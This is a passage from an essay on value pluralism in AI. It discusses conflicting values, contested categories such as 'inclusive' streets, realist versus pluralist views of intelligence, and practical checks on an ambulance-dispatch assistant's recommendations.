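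Truths about values may not fit together like this. Queloz draws on the value pluralism of the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that distinct values such as liberty, equality, honesty and kindness can conflict, and that no common unit or fixed rule settles every conflict. If two beliefs about the grid conflict, at least one is false, but if honesty requires telling a friend something painful and kindness requires keeping quiet, both demands may be real. Someone who keeps quiet can reasonably regret having been dishonest, even if she would do it again. A developer who removed every such conflict from the training data would also remove truths about values.

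Queloz also describes two traditions that reject this picture. Kantians hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so two demands that can't be met together can't both be duties. Utilitarians hold that honesty and kindness matter only through their effects on a single value, such as satisfying people's preferences, so they seem to conflict only because nobody has finished calculating which choice best serves that value. If either tradition is right, truths about values fit together better than Queloz thinks. Regret doesn't settle the matter, because people also regret things they had no duty to avoid.

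Even a value pluralist can make more use of coherence than Queloz's argument might suggest. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against telling him" don't contradict each other, any more than "the wind is helping the cyclist" contradicts "the hill is slowing her down". A system that accepts both statements and then denies that honesty counts at all in an identical case has made a mistake. But it can't work out from the two statements alone whether to tell him. Queloz says this takes a judgment of importance, which has to come from the person who must act. The judgment needn't be arbitrary, since people can have reasons for ranking one value above another in a particular case even without a common unit.

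He gives the example of Kaleido, a model that other researchers built to recognize conflicting values. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates 100 considerations, filters them and scores each for relevance. But GPT-4 produced Kaleido's training data, so the scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in that situation, not how much the value should matter to the person deciding whether to lie.

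Value pluralism differs from relativism about values. A relativist would say that equality matters only from the standpoint of people who care about it. Berlin thought that competing goods could be real and legitimate even though nobody could fully achieve them all. On his view, an ambulance manager who ignores the villagers' long waits is overlooking something that matters, whether or not he cares about it.

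Value pluralism is also not a claim about what sentences mean, so someone can accept it and reject pluralism about interpretation, or the reverse. Suppose the managers all agree that "fair" means equal waits. "The village is the fairest base" then has only one meaning, and it is true, but the managers can still disagree about whether fairness is worth making 19,000 people wait two minutes longer. Conversely, a utilitarian who recognizes only one value can accept that other people use "fair" in two senses.

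### When people dispute the category

The managers' table contains only waiting times and omits anything else people care about. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Mushkani (2026) argues that AI systems impose categories like these as well as values. He uses the term "ontological flattening" for cases where designers turn a contested idea that depends on circumstances into a fixed category or score, treat the result as neutral, and discard disagreement or context, while the people affected have no real means of changing the category. Simplifying an idea doesn't count as flattening if the designers record what they left out and let people challenge it.

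One of his cases is a model that predicts how inclusive a street is. The researchers interviewed 28 people and had 12 people rate 60 locations, three on each of 20 streets. They trained the model on street-level images of these locations and applied it to about 45,000 images. Participants connected inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging. But the model uses only images, which can show trees and benches without showing that a café turns some people away, so its scores can drift towards how attractive a street looks.

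The model made separate predictions for different groups of people, but every group's opinion still had to fit the chosen criteria and depend on something visible in a photograph. Mushkani considers this only "outcome pluralism", meaning that the system offers many outputs. He also wants "procedural pluralism", in which the people affected have a say over the categories, the evidence and later revisions.

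The case shows how flattening can happen, but not how often. It comes from one of Mushkani's own earlier studies, and he doesn't rely on the model's reported accuracy because the training and test images may have included views of the same street. He also hasn't shown that his proposed audit for detecting flattening improves decisions. It is still true that someone can compare the admissible interpretations of "inclusive" without error and leave out the one that matters most to the residents.

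But residents can also agree on a bad category. If most people in a neighbourhood call a street unsafe because members of a minority gather there, consulting them won't remove the prejudice. Mushkani would exclude that idea of safety by appealing to people's rights. This limit is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about values rather than on what the majority recognizes.

### Is intelligence one thing?

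Researchers also disagree about what "intelligent" means, although it sounds more scientific than "inclusive". In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish two views, with many positions in between. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Intelligence pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, and that no common scale measures them.

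Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence is a clear example of realism. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ *w*_μ *V*_μ(π),

where *V*_μ(π) is how well the agent does in environment μ and *w*_μ is the weight of that environment. Suppose one system scores 90 for navigation and 40 for negotiation, while another scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, the second system wins by 70 to 65. If navigation gets 80% of the weight, the first wins by 80 to 64. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, but a pluralist will ask why simplicity should decide the matter. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on open ground but badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful.

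But no choice of weights would rank a third system that scored 50 and 30 above either of the others, just as none could justify the alphabetical rule for the cycling assistant. The pluralist described by Oldenburg and colleagues rejects even this comparison as a measure of intelligence, which goes further than bounded pluralism requires. They also acknowledge that pluralism risks counting every way of coping with an environment as intelligent, in which case the word would no longer exclude anything.

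The two views lead researchers to opposite conclusions from the same results. When larger language models improved at many tasks at once, realists saw progress towards general intelligence. In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-4 as possibly an early and incomplete form of it. Pluralists saw models learning more of the patterns that help on tests people had chosen. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast Bubeck's paper with one by Melanie Mitchell, which repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's warning that a monkey climbing a tree hasn't made progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's paper dates from 2021, before GPT-4, so the warning is a general one and can't be a reading of the same results.

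Researchers can settle part of this disagreement with calculations. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which realists took as a real leap in reasoning. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. Marking the same answers digit by digit would show steadier progress, and if the leap disappears, it came from the marking scheme. That still doesn't settle whether the model does arithmetic in the same sense as a person.

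The two sides also explain failures differently. If a model fails at planning, for example, realists tend to see an engineering problem that more training can solve, while pluralists see a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way. As with interpretations of a network, either explanation is worth more if its supporters say in advance what would count against it, which a pluralist fails to do by calling a test irrelevant only after a model has passed it.

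### Checks that still work

The ambulance managers can check the facts behind a recommendation before they agree on what is fair. If the assistant ignored the estuary and used straight-line distance, it might predict that an ambulance based in the town would reach the village in 5 minutes instead of 40. The town would then look like the better base for everyone, with waits of 8 minutes in the town and 5 in the village instead of 10 in each. Managers on both sides of the argument could discover the mistake with a test drive.

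They can also check for consistency by giving the assistant the same figures with the place names changed. If its recommendation changes, it is being inconsistent, because a name isn't a relevant difference. Passing this test doesn't show that the recommendation is right, since an assistant that always neglected small villages would also pass.

If the service promised to consult both communities and answer their objections before deciding, anyone with access to the records can check whether it did. The records should also show what power people had. Mushkani distinguishes being consulted from being able to pause or veto a decision, and a service that held a meeting after choosing the base would have offered neither. A procedure can still be unfair even if everyone followed it. Similarly, anyone can count the 129 errors in the VariErr data again and still object to the rule that produced them.

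Researchers can also measure how much people agree when they apply a category. In another of Mushkani's cases, 12 people described 100 urban scenes along 30 dimensions, and on some dimensions they agreed less than chance would predict. Scoring an AI model against a single "correct" answer makes little sense for those dimensions, though it may still be useful for more visible features of a street.

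Finally, the managers can ask the villagers whether waiting time is what they mean by a fair service. The villagers might reply that an ambulance that arrives in 10 minutes is little help if the hospital is another 40 minutes away by road. The managers' figures would still be correct, but the managers would need to add a column for travel time to the hospital.
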